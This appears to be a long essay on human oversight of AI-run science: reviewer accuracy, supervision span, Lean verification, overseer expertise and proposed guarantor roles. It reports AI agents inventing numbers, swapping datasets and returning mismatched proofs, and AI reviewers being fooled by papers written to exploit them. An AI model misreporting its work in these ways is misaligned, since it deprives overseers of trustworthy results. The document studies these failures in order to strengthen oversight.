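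False alarms take up the overseer's time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. A reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2 met all three criteria in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other 40% of the agent's criticisms fell short in some way, and the scientists needed about nine and a half minutes per criticism to tell which ones did. At that rate, an overseer would need nearly five hours to assess 30 criticisms.

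Adding AI reviewers brings diminishing returns because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Litvak's pooled result suggests that mixing different systems works better, at least for finding errors. AI reviewers can also be manipulated. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test in which AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers, written to exploit them, at rates of up to 82%.

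### Human oversight as something to measure

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to decide between options, as they do when approving or rejecting a result. Combinations outperformed both the person and the AI where the person was the better of the two to begin with. Most of the tasks were much shorter than a research project, so the averages may not apply to research, but the assumption that a person and an AI together will do at least as well as either alone needs evidence in each new setting.

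Policies have often required human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight those policies require, so requiring it creates a false sense of security and lets institutions shift blame onto the human overseers. He wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

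Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI-run research in their survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*. They describe a "verification gap", in which systems can now finish research tasks but outsiders often cannot verify the claims. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

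A claim is only as trustworthy as the strongest independent check it has passed. In nearly every system that Ding and colleagues reviewed, a scientist approves something along the way. The value of that approval depends on whether the scientist can tell good output from bad and acts on the difference. A record that says "approved" shows neither, because a result that someone examined for a day looks the same in the file as one they approved with little scrutiny. Ding and colleagues conclude that human oversight is one more stage of verification, and that its reliability has to be established like that of any other stage.

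There are several reasons to doubt that human oversight of AI-run research is reliable by default. Explanations from an AI system do not consistently help people judge its output. Reviewers who overrate their own skill may also reject good advice, so making them more suspicious would not solve the problem. In one experiment, a coding agent never completed a full task when people gave it feedback based only on its visible output, because the causes of the bugs lay in the program's logic and internal state. The agent began to converge on working solutions once the feedback drew on the code.

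The survey ranks eight kinds of check by how sound they are and how hard they are to fool. Formal proof comes first, expert human judgement sixth, and a model's own opinion last. Physical measurement is third, which seems high given A-Lab, where the measurements were real but outside chemists had to correct the interpretation. A test checks only what someone designed it to check, so people are still useful for judging whether it checks the right thing.

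Assessing a reviewer's reliability requires measuring at least the share of faulty outputs they flag and the share of sound ones they flag by mistake. Someone who rejects everything would look perfect if only the first were measured. An institution can measure both by mixing planted errors into ordinary work, but few seem to do so for AI-run research.

### How much one person can check

Even a good reviewer has limited hours. Research on people who control several robots supplies a rule of thumb for the span of supervision, the number of agents one person can oversee without missing what matters:

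span ≈ (time an agent runs unattended ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If each agent runs for 240 minutes between checks and each check takes 30 minutes, one person can oversee nine agents, checking the other eight while the first one runs. If a proper check takes 180 minutes, one person can oversee only two.

Questions from different agents arrive together, but the formula assumes that agents finish at convenient moments and that switching between them takes no time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this case, with a person who is available only now and then and answers at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have settled itself may delay another agent that needs an answer, so whether an agent should ask depends on what the others need. Interventions also reduce the span. If half of the 240-minute runs need an extra 30 minutes of help, the average human time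 per run rises from 30 minutes to 45, and the span drops from nine to about six.

That rate is plausible, since OpenAI's staff stepped in on more than half of their longer successful tasks. They also ran only about three agents' worth of work per person, not nine, although they had other work to do. People elsewhere supervise their systems more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many overseers to hire.

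The formula also doesn't account for whether the checks find faults. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty and a reviewer spots 60% of the faulty outputs they read. Each check then has a 3% chance of finding a fault (0.05 × 0.60), and 20 checks have about a 46% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰). The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Faulty outputs | Faults the reviewer spots | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
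|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 46% | 99 |
| 5% | 30% | 26% | 199 |
| 20% | 30% | 71% | 49 |

When a reviewer finds no faults, that is only weak evidence that there are none. In the first row, if a reviewer reads 20 outputs and finds nothing wrong, there is still about a one in three chance that at least one of them is faulty. The calculations also treat every fault as independent. If an agent makes the same subtle mistake in every output, a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it each time.

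The fault rate for current research agents may be higher than 5%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an evaluation in which five of twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. With faults that common, a reviewer would soon find one but would have difficulty getting through the rest.

The faster overseers work, the less carefully they can check. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty, and a 30-minute check catches 10% of the faults while a three-hour check catches 60%. Over 100 eight-hour days, a hurried overseer checks 1,600 outputs and catches eight of the 80 faulty ones. A careful overseer checks about 267 and catches eight of about 13. If the institution counts only the errors found, their records look equally good, even though the hurried overseer missed 72 faulty outputs and the careful one about five. These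 detection rates are invented, and the real ones will differ between fields, but an institution that sets a span without knowing them cannot tell whether its overseers are hurried or careful.

### Choosing what to check

Since nobody can read everything, some researchers are trying to direct human attention to where it is most useful. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built a set of linked charts for a person overseeing a whole stream of AI-written papers. They tried it on FARS, a system that began running in February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. If each check took three hours, one person working full time would need about twelve weeks to check what FARS produced in under three weeks.

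AIMC takes in the papers, their scores and comments from an automated reviewer, and information such as subject area. It extracts recurring criticisms from the comments, shows which ones occur together and how they change over time, and compares scores between fields. A final chart helps the user decide what to read by plotting each paper's "impact", which is its review score, against its novelty. Novelty is the average of 1/frequency over the paper's keywords, so a paper with three keywords that occur once, twice and four times in the collection scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or about 0.58.

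The case study covered the first 103 papers. About three-quarters scored between 5 and 6, which Pal and Mueller class as acceptable. Low-scoring papers were more often criticised for weak comparisons, missing related work and limited statistics. But the same automated reviews supplied both the scores and the criticisms, so this mostly shows that the reviews were internally consistent. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and the reviews could compound, and that domain experts have not yet formally evaluated the tool. Nobody has measured whether an overseer who uses it finds more errors, or can supervise more agents, than one who doesn't. The tool works from finished papers and reviews, although its makers suggest adding logs and execution traces later. The tests above suggest that this addition would matter more than better charts.

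*The Novelty Ceiling*, an abstract by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, is a theoretical attempt to work out how much human checking is enough. It considers a closed loop in which an AI system both proposes hypotheses and judges them, using an evaluator trained on existing work. When a hypothesis is far enough from that work, the evaluator's judgements give no reliable information, and this distance is the novelty ceiling. The proof uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory, which sets limits on how well a learner can generalise from examples. In the proof, the ceiling depends on how widely the training material is spread and on the VC-dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. A larger model or a longer run does not raise it. Left alone, the loop settles into proposing hypotheses below the ceiling.

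The minimum oversight rate is the fraction of hypotheses that must go to a human expert to maintain a chosen rate of genuinely novel discoveries. This fraction falls exponentially with the number of varied examples added to the training material, so an institution could use better data to reduce the expert time it needs. For a fixed amount of expert time, sending the expert the most novel hypotheses works better than sending random ones or those with the highest system uncertainty. In experiments on rediscovering physics equations and predicting which drugs act on which proteins, the observed ceilings were within 8% of the calculated ones.

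This framing is useful, but reading *r\** as a staffing ratio would be a mistake. It applies to loops that depend on a learned evaluator, and fits less well where a physical experiment decides which hypothesis survives. The abstract gives no error rate for the human expert, and an expert who misjudges some hypotheses would presumably have to review more of them. Most importantly, *r\** concerns novelty, not correctness. A rule that sends a person only the most surprising hypotheses would leave ordinary ones unread, such as the hypothesis that a coating slows corrosion.

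## What expertise would an overseer need?

Sending an overseer the right outputs achieves little if that person can't recognise faults in them. Nobody seems to have compared people from different backgrounds on the same AI-run project, so the best available guide to the expertise they need is the record of past failures. Those failures suggest that an overseer needs five abilities.

### Five abilities

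The overseer has to know the field well enough to recognise an implausible result before anyone points out the fault. This means writing down the expected result before reading the agent's summary, naming other explanations for the data, and recognising old work presented as new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed.

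Second, an overseer needs skill in statistics and experimental design. They must be able to say in advance what result would count against the hypothesis, and work out afterwards how far chance or the choice of data could explain what the agent found. *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), from the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, describes an event where Stephen Salerno, a public health researcher, suggested starting with where the data came from, why someone collected them, whom or what they leave out, and whether an apparent relationship makes causal sense. In the corrosion example, asking what the analysis left out would have led straight to the five missing plates.

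Third, the overseer needs to understand how AI research agents behave and fail, because their mistakes differ from a student's. Current systems may overstate a published result they cite, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Many people reading a colleague's paper would skim the routine steps and focus on the clever ones, but an overseer who does this will miss errors in the routine steps. The overseer should check citations against their sources, recompute a few routine steps chosen at random, and repeat a run with the options in a different order. That last check would have exposed Agent Laboratory's tendency to pick the first four datasets on a list. Knowledge of particular faults goes out of date when the model changes, so the overseer also has to be able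 to test new versions themselves.

The fourth ability is reading code, logs and provenance records, which show the data, code, model and decisions behind a result. The overseer should be able to trace any number in the paper back to the raw file, list what the agent discarded on the way, and rerun the analysis. This doesn't require a professional programmer, and an audit agent can do much of the searching. But the overseer must be able to tell when the audit agent is wrong, as one was in the test by Queen and colleagues.

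In physical laboratories, overseers also need to know how to control hazards and operate equipment by hand. In *Safe-SDL* (2026), researchers mainly at Chinese institutes propose a safety framework for self-driving laboratories. They write that operators must understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise when a person needs to step in, and keep up the skills to run the equipment by hand when the automation fails. They don't provide a syllabus, and they acknowledge that training and certification for these operators still need development.

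The incidents they list give some idea of what an operator would have to recognise: reactions that overwhelmed the cooling system, robots that collided after something blocked a sensor, misidentified materials that led to incompatible combinations of chemicals, and departures from protocol that compromised biological containment. The job also requires the ability to stop the robot, make the apparatus safe, and finish or abandon the step by hand.

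Flash Joule heating can take a sample above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so the overseer of a process this fast has to judge the limits beforehand. *Safe-SDL* proposes giving a system more autonomy only after it has completed many operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. The overseer should be able to work out how strong this evidence of safety is. If one operation in 100 caused an accident, 300 operations would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A clean record of that length is therefore reasonable evidence that the accident rate is below 1%, which might be acceptable if the accidents are water spills but not if they are explosions.

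### Mathematics: checking the statement

The balance between these abilities depends on the field. In mathematics, software can do much of the checking, and a recent OpenAI release shows how much is left to people.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI supplied proofs in the formal language Lean for many of the results and warned that some of the others could contain errors. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

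The day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding them.

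If a result has no Lean proof, the overseer has to read the argument as a referee would, which requires expertise in that area of mathematics. For an earlier set of ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Specialists also have to find the results worth reviewing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

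A Lean file contains a statement, the definitions it depends on, and a proof. The software confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but it can't confirm that the statement matches the claim in the paper. If the formal version contains an extra assumption, Lean will accept a proof of a weaker theorem than the one the paper announces. An overseer checking a Lean proof therefore has to compare its assumptions, definitions, conclusion and quantifiers (phrases such as "for every" and "there exists") with those in the paper. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) makes this comparison before it starts large-scale proving, because work on the wrong theorem is wasted.

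Mismatches between a paper's statements and their formal translations are fairly common. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 papers into Lean, and all the resulting proofs passed the software's check. Four experts then found 21 statements, in seven of the papers, that did not faithfully match the originals.

People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people formalised and reviewed by hand. Later AI audits revealed mistakes in 11 of them. For seven others, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. An overseer of formal mathematics should probably use AI audits as well. But *M2F* (2026) leaves the final decision to a human expert, because AI reviewers may fail in the same places as the AI system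 that wrote the statement.

*EconCSLib* (2026) gives reviewers a screen that shows a paper's statement beside the Lean statement, along with a version that an AI system has translated back from Lean without seeing the paper. Its developers call the human comparison the main bottleneck and the most common source of problems. For example, the formal version may assume something the paper proves.

A written argument may be wrong even if the statement it supports is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factoring is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct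 factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof therefore passed even though the argument it was meant to translate was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. To control one quantity, the paper uses bounds on four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Someone still has to check the paper before other mathematicians build on its intermediate steps.

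Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that faithful translation is therefore harder in general than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that software will fail on a particular paper, or that a person will do better.

Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits the work it draws on. Specialists who read OpenAI's August results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

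### Machine learning and wet laboratories

In machine learning, where experimental results have no equivalent of a Lean proof, the overseer mainly checks for leakage and selective reporting. To check for leakage, the overseer reads the code that divides the data and confirms that nothing from the test set influenced training or the choice of method.

To detect selective reporting, an overseer needs enough statistics to suspect a score and enough skill with logs to find the unreported runs. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method on a test set of 500 examples, and each version's true accuracy is 70%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about two percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02). If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average. A paper that reports only this score would appear to show a four-point gain when there was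 none.

In a wet laboratory, where people or robots handle physical samples, a sample may differ from its record even when the data are genuine and the analysis is correct. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made the intended compound and an unexpected ring-shaped by-product of the same mass. The laboratory used mass spectrometry, which distinguishes molecules by their mass-to-charge ratio, so the two looked alike. The system treated the step as a success, continued, and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information about how a molecule's atoms are connected.

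A-Lab's X-ray patterns could not distinguish ordered from disordered crystals. A useful test for a prospective overseer would be to name, for each instrument, two different samples that would give the same reading and a second method that would tell them apart. The overseer should also be able to run a known standard and a blank to find out whether a strange result comes from the sample or the instrument.

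The table shows how the five abilities apply in each field.

| Ability | Mathematics with Lean proofs | Machine learning | Wet laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field knowledge | Compare the formal statement with the claim and recognise known results | Judge whether the benchmarks are hard enough and the comparisons fair | Name other substances or effects that fit the data |
| Statistics and design | Mostly unnecessary; try special cases instead | Work out how much of the best score is luck | Choose controls, repeats and calibration standards |
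| Knowledge of agents | Look for added assumptions and overstated citations | Look for replaced data and ideas dropped too soon | Look for plausible instructions that would be unsafe to carry out |
| Records and code | Read definitions and check for added axioms or gaps in the proof | Trace the data split and find every run | Match each sample to its handling and instrument logs |
| Hazards and manual work | None | None in purely computational work | Stop the equipment, make it safe and repeat a step by hand |

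### Could one person oversee many fields?

Few people will have all the necessary abilities even in one field, but an institution might still want a generalist to oversee work across several departments. A distinction from the sociology of science helps in judging whether that could work. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Harry Collins and Robert Evans separate contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, specialists could not tell his written answers to technical questions from those of a real physicist, though this did not mean he could do the physics.

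An overseer with interactional expertise could question a research team, follow the answers and notice when one was evasive. But people acquire this expertise through long contact with a field's practitioners, so nobody could have it in dozens of fields. Language models learn from text and are very good at discussing research, so an overseer who can only discuss the work is testing the agent on what it does best, and may accept a fluent explanation of a worthless analysis. The chemists who disputed A-Lab's results could analyse the X-ray patterns themselves, so they did not need to discuss anything with the system.

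A generalist could do part of the job. Someone with no training in chemistry can confirm that the raw data exist, count the runs, and compare the instructions with the report. They could discover that an agent had replaced a dataset, but would probably not notice that a supposedly new material was an ordinary mixed oxide.

A field specialist can judge whether the result makes sense, often without access to the software, as the A-Lab critics and the scientist at the synchrotron did. Other scientists will also expect the specialist to defend the result. But many specialists can't read the code, and someone who checks an agent's work as they would a student's will check the wrong things.

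The case for an AI specialist is that many of the faults Luo and colleagues found were visible only in the logs and code, and agents working in other fields probably have the same faults. One AI specialist could serve several research groups. But an AI specialist would usually lack knowledge of the scientific field. Ai2 found that AutoDiscovery, its system for generating hypotheses from data, could produce ideas that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. The system became much more useful once cancer researchers contributed their knowledge of the field.

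A pair of overseers could cover both kinds of fault, but a pair costs more, and each person may assume that the other has checked something. In the corrosion example, the chemist might assume the AI specialist had approved the data-cleaning routine, while the AI specialist assumed there was a chemical reason to drop the five plates. To avoid this, each needs enough interactional expertise in the other's field to ask about such a step, and one of them has to be responsible for the whole result.

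*Safe-SDL* divides responsibility further. Scientists and principal investigators are responsible for the purpose and ethics of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the operating limits, and equipment suppliers and system integrators for the hardware. This division makes sense for preventing accidents, but it does not explicitly make anyone responsible for whether the findings are correct.

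The best starting point is probably a field specialist who is responsible for the result, with help from an AI specialist who works across several projects. Nobody has tested this arrangement against the alternatives. In machine learning, one person may be able to fill both roles. A laboratory with serious physical hazards would also need someone who knows the equipment.

### Taste and tacit knowledge

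Practitioners also often mention scientific taste. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, a research scientist at Ai2, describes it as the judgement to tell an interesting result from one that is trivial, implausible, already understood or unlikely to lead anywhere.

Some of this can go into written instructions. A literature search can show whether a result is already known, and a list of physical limits can help identify an implausible one. Rules for what is trivial or likely to lead nowhere are harder to write, since good scientists often disagree about both. Even a good list of objections isn't enough. The automated reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues produced one, but only the human experts recognised which problems should have stopped the project.

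Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can't fully put into words. Collins studied it in the 1970s among scientists building a new type of laser. He found that nobody succeeded from published articles alone, and that those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The articles could be accurate and still omit things the builders needed to know, because the authors had not thought to mention them or did not realise they knew them.

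Automation forces people to write down some of this knowledge. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, a trained biologist understands the instruction "maintain sterile technique", but a robot can follow it only after someone has spelled out how to decontaminate surfaces, manage airflow and handle tools. Similarly, moving ten microlitres of liquid between containers becomes a sequence of six movements along three axes, with limits on position, speed and acceleration.

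Written rules work for situations that someone has foreseen. The overseer's tacit knowledge matters most when something unforeseen happens, such as when a liquid has an odd colour or a pump sounds wrong and no rule covers it. Overseers who lost their practical skills would be more likely to miss such signs. An institution can list the known warning signs, but it would be unwise to rely on the list instead of someone who has done the experiment.

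### When the system knows more than the overseer

Even an overseer with good taste may face work that is too difficult for them to evaluate. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI has not released it, and a committee of five physicists will decide whether to do so once they are convinced it is correct, Hindustan Times reports.

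Some checks don't require the overseer to know more than the system. If there is a formal proof, the statement and its definitions may be short enough to check even when the proof is not. An overseer can also test the consequences of a result. Setting x = 0 exposed the false factorisation, and Gary Peltz's liver-cell tests showed which drugs blocked scarring, whether or not anyone could follow the AI system's reasons for choosing them. Finally, an overseer can check provenance, such as whether an agent dropped data or hid failed runs, without being better at the science than the agent.

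It can also be easier to confirm an error than to find it. Abraham Flaxman, an editor at the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality*, told the Ai2 event about a researcher who used an AI system to test algorithms from his own published papers. It flagged an error in one. The researcher investigated, concluded the AI system was right, and asked the journal to retract the paper. Overseers could use AI systems this way on work they couldn't fully check unaided, as long as they can follow each criticism.

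This doesn't work for faults that nobody points out, particularly omissions, or for work that the overseer can't understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the 722 manuscripts because it dealt with one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the release, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". These reactions don't prove that a result is wrong, but they give an overseer no reason to approve it.

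In such cases the overseer must be able to withhold approval without having found a mistake, and to state exactly what they have checked. "I compared the statement and definitions with the paper, but did not follow the proof" is much more useful to the next reader than "approved".

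## Which oversight roles have been proposed, created or required by law?

An overseer can withhold approval only if they hold a post with that power. Researchers have proposed such posts, mostly in a few sentences. Universities have appointed AI officers, but not to oversee AI-run research. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let into their companies come closest to doing that as a job. European law requires trained human overseers for some AI systems, but the requirement doesn't cover most scientific research.

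### The AI guarantor and the AI validator

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) come closest to proposing a job title for the overseer. In the last paragraph of *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, a short essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, they suggest that research teams might add a role specific to AI, such as an AI-validation expert or an AI guarantor. This person would take responsibility for the integrity of work that AI produced or helped to produce, so that others could hold one contributor accountable for it.

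Hosseini and colleagues don't distinguish between the two titles, but the words suggest that a validator checks the work and a guarantor answers for it. A team could split these jobs, with a statistician validating an analysis that the principal investigator then guarantees. If the statistician missed the five corroded plates, it would matter whether the guarantor had been entitled to rely on that check. Hosseini and colleagues don't address this, nor do they specify the person's qualifications, working time, or power to stop a project or block a paper. They place the role inside the research team, so the overseer would presumably work for the person whose results they check.

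Hosseini and colleagues support their proposal by comparing researchers who rely too much on agents with drivers who crashed Teslas while using driving assistance. They argue that an undetected error creates a responsibility gap if the researcher lacked training, did not know the system's limits, or could not have checked the result.

By that argument, the proposed guarantor would close the gap only if they had the training, knew the limits and could do the check.

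Some results may be impossible for anyone to check. Hosseini and colleagues mention that scientists might label such knowledge provisional, as they do with preprints (papers posted before peer review). A guarantor could then at least sign for the results without claiming that they had been checked.

The essay gives more space to a different remedy, deciding which tasks people should keep. Scientists might decide, for instance, that trainees should go on doing some experiments on protein interactions, or that people should stay involved in decisions about funding and publication. If people keep a task, nobody has to guarantee an agent's work on it, though Hosseini and colleagues expect resistance because the work would take longer. They also point out that whistleblowers exposed some of the worst cases of research misconduct, and that a laboratory with fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers.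 In a small team, the AI guarantor might be the only person able to report misconduct.

### The guarantor of 1997

"Guarantor" is an older term in scientific publishing. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that papers should replace the list of authors with a list of contributors and what each one did. A list of authors does not tell readers who did which part of the work, or who should answer for it if it is wrong. Under the proposal, at least one contributor would also act as guarantor and answer for the whole work.

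*Authorship Matrix*, a later proposal for measuring each author's share of a paper, restates the 1997 definition of a guarantor as someone who has contributed substantially and has also made added efforts to organise, oversee and double-check the entire project. Under that definition, a guarantor had to do some checking as well as sign, two duties that the newer titles seem to separate.

According to *Authorship Matrix*, the guarantor will usually be a senior scientist who started the work, obtained the funding and led the team. It recommends a single guarantor for papers with about five authors or fewer, to avoid diluting responsibility. Applied to AI-run research, this would usually make the principal investigator the guarantor, even if they can't read the agent's code.

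*Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* questions whether anyone can be fully responsible for a paper if no one took an active part in all the planning, data collection and analysis. In a human collaboration, a central researcher can partly make up for this by learning how the others work, following their progress and discussing difficulties with them. The problem is more serious in AI-run research, where most of the steps may have involved no person at all. But a complete log would let the guarantor see more of an agent's work than they could usually see of a colleague's, if they can read it and have the time.

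Some journals require papers to name a guarantor. One medical journal's form defines a guarantor as someone who takes full responsibility for the work or for how the team ran the study, had access to the data, and controlled the decision to publish. Shah, Shah and Awais completed this form for *Commentary on “Setting up a COVID-19 care facility at a prison”* and named the author who had drafted it, although they had no study of their own to guarantee. The definition doesn't require guarantors to say what they checked, so adding an "AI guarantor" line to the same form would probably also produce a name without that information.

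### King's responsibility map

King begins with the duties and doesn't specify who should hold them. He argues that responsibility should depend on each person's or organisation's control over the action, knowledge of the risk or reasonable chance of foreseeing it, capacity to prevent the harm, and formal duties. He considers it too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything a system does, because the model's developer may know of a limitation that the user can't see, an institution may authorise a system without providing enough supervision, and a principal investigator may approve an unsafe experiment.

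To put this into practice, an institution would draw up a responsibility map before deploying an autonomous system. The map would specify:

- who may authorise each class of experiment
- who monitors the work
- who can suspend the system
- who verifies the conclusions
- who investigates failures
- who reports incidents
- who is legally and ethically accountable

The corrosion laboratory could easily fill in some of these lines. The principal investigator authorises the work and is accountable for it, and the student who started the run could presumably stop it. But nobody has the job of verifying the conclusions, and nobody would investigate the missing plates unless a colleague alleged misconduct. Drawing the map before the run would have revealed both gaps.

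King argues that putting a name on the map is not enough. He warns that if someone merely signs off when an automated process has finished, the institution may look accountable although nobody has really reviewed the work. He says real oversight requires adequate information, time, authority and competence to intervene. Studies described earlier show what happens when one of these is missing. The reviewers in the test by Queen and colleagues who had only the paper and the code lacked information, and the marketing professionals who could not follow an AI system's analysis lacked competence.

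King does not want a person to approve every action, because this may slow research without making it more reliable. He would vary oversight with the system's track record, the uncertainty, the consequences of an error and whether it could be reversed. For published papers, he would keep human guarantors and give the AI system a permanent, citable identity in the record of contributions, so that readers can see what it did.

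The map does not specify how many people an institution needs. A university could write the principal investigator's name on all seven lines, and the map would look complete even though oversight would not change. The four conditions guard against this only if someone checks whether the named person meets them.

A map would also go out of date. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), a policy playbook that followed expert roundtables, raises the question of how researchers can preserve provenance and accountability when AI systems change rapidly. An institution would need to review the map each time its AI model changes, because the people named on it may not know the new model's faults.

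*Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (Korsen, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the experts who drew up the five principles that Noble reports also called for a national body, the Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of AI in Science. The council would give continuing guidance on responsibilities and good practice. It could write a standard responsibility map, but institutions would still have to find people to do the checking.

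### University AI officers

Several American universities have appointed a chief AI officer, a post that seems suited to oversight. The University of Utah's first is Manish Parashar, a computational scientist who has worked on science policy in the White House. In IT Brew's *Why the University of Utah decided to hire a CAIO*, he describes his job as coordinating AI across the university, developing guidelines, sharing good practice, training people and providing tools. He also sets rules on which data people may use with which tool.

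The University of Arizona's chief AI officer, David Ebert, is leading work on a "roadmap" for AI in teaching, research and administration. He told the Arizona Daily Star that 250 people applied to the university's AI leadership programmes, which selected 49. Researchers can also apply for help using AI in their projects. A staff of 25 works with successful applicants for six months to build a prototype and put it into use.

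Neither Parashar nor Ebert describes a duty to check research results. Arizona's 25 staff probably know a lot about how these tools fail, so some of them might make good AI specialists of the kind discussed in the previous section. But their current task is to get a system working, and it would be unwise for the people who built a system to be the only ones checking its output.

The University at Buffalo placed its new Office of AI Innovation and Integration within its research administration, which might be a more natural place for checking results. The office supports AI projects from concept to implementation and passes on funders' reporting standards and rules about ethics, privacy and security, according to Dams-O'Connor (2026). Its director, Neeti Pokhriyal, works with liaison fellows from departments across the university, who identify needs, support pilot projects and spread good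 practice. The fellows could tell a research group that a funder wants AI use reported, but checking whether the report is accurate is a much larger task.

Universities often leave the checking to whoever runs the agent. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, does this explicitly in its handbook. Its *Agentic AI in Research* advises users to review an agent's work more carefully as the agent becomes more capable and autonomous, and to treat results from fully autonomous runs as leads that still need verification. This is good advice for an experienced researcher, but in the corrosion example it would make the doctoral student the overseer.

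Job titles are an imperfect guide to who oversees AI-run research. The scientist at the New York synchrotron who directed a team of agents for more than 50 hours did much of an overseer's work as part of running an experiment. Other laboratories may well have staff who do the same without a separate post.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

AI companies have set out the most detailed terms for this kind of work. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that pledge. At least one team was in place at Anthropic by late November.

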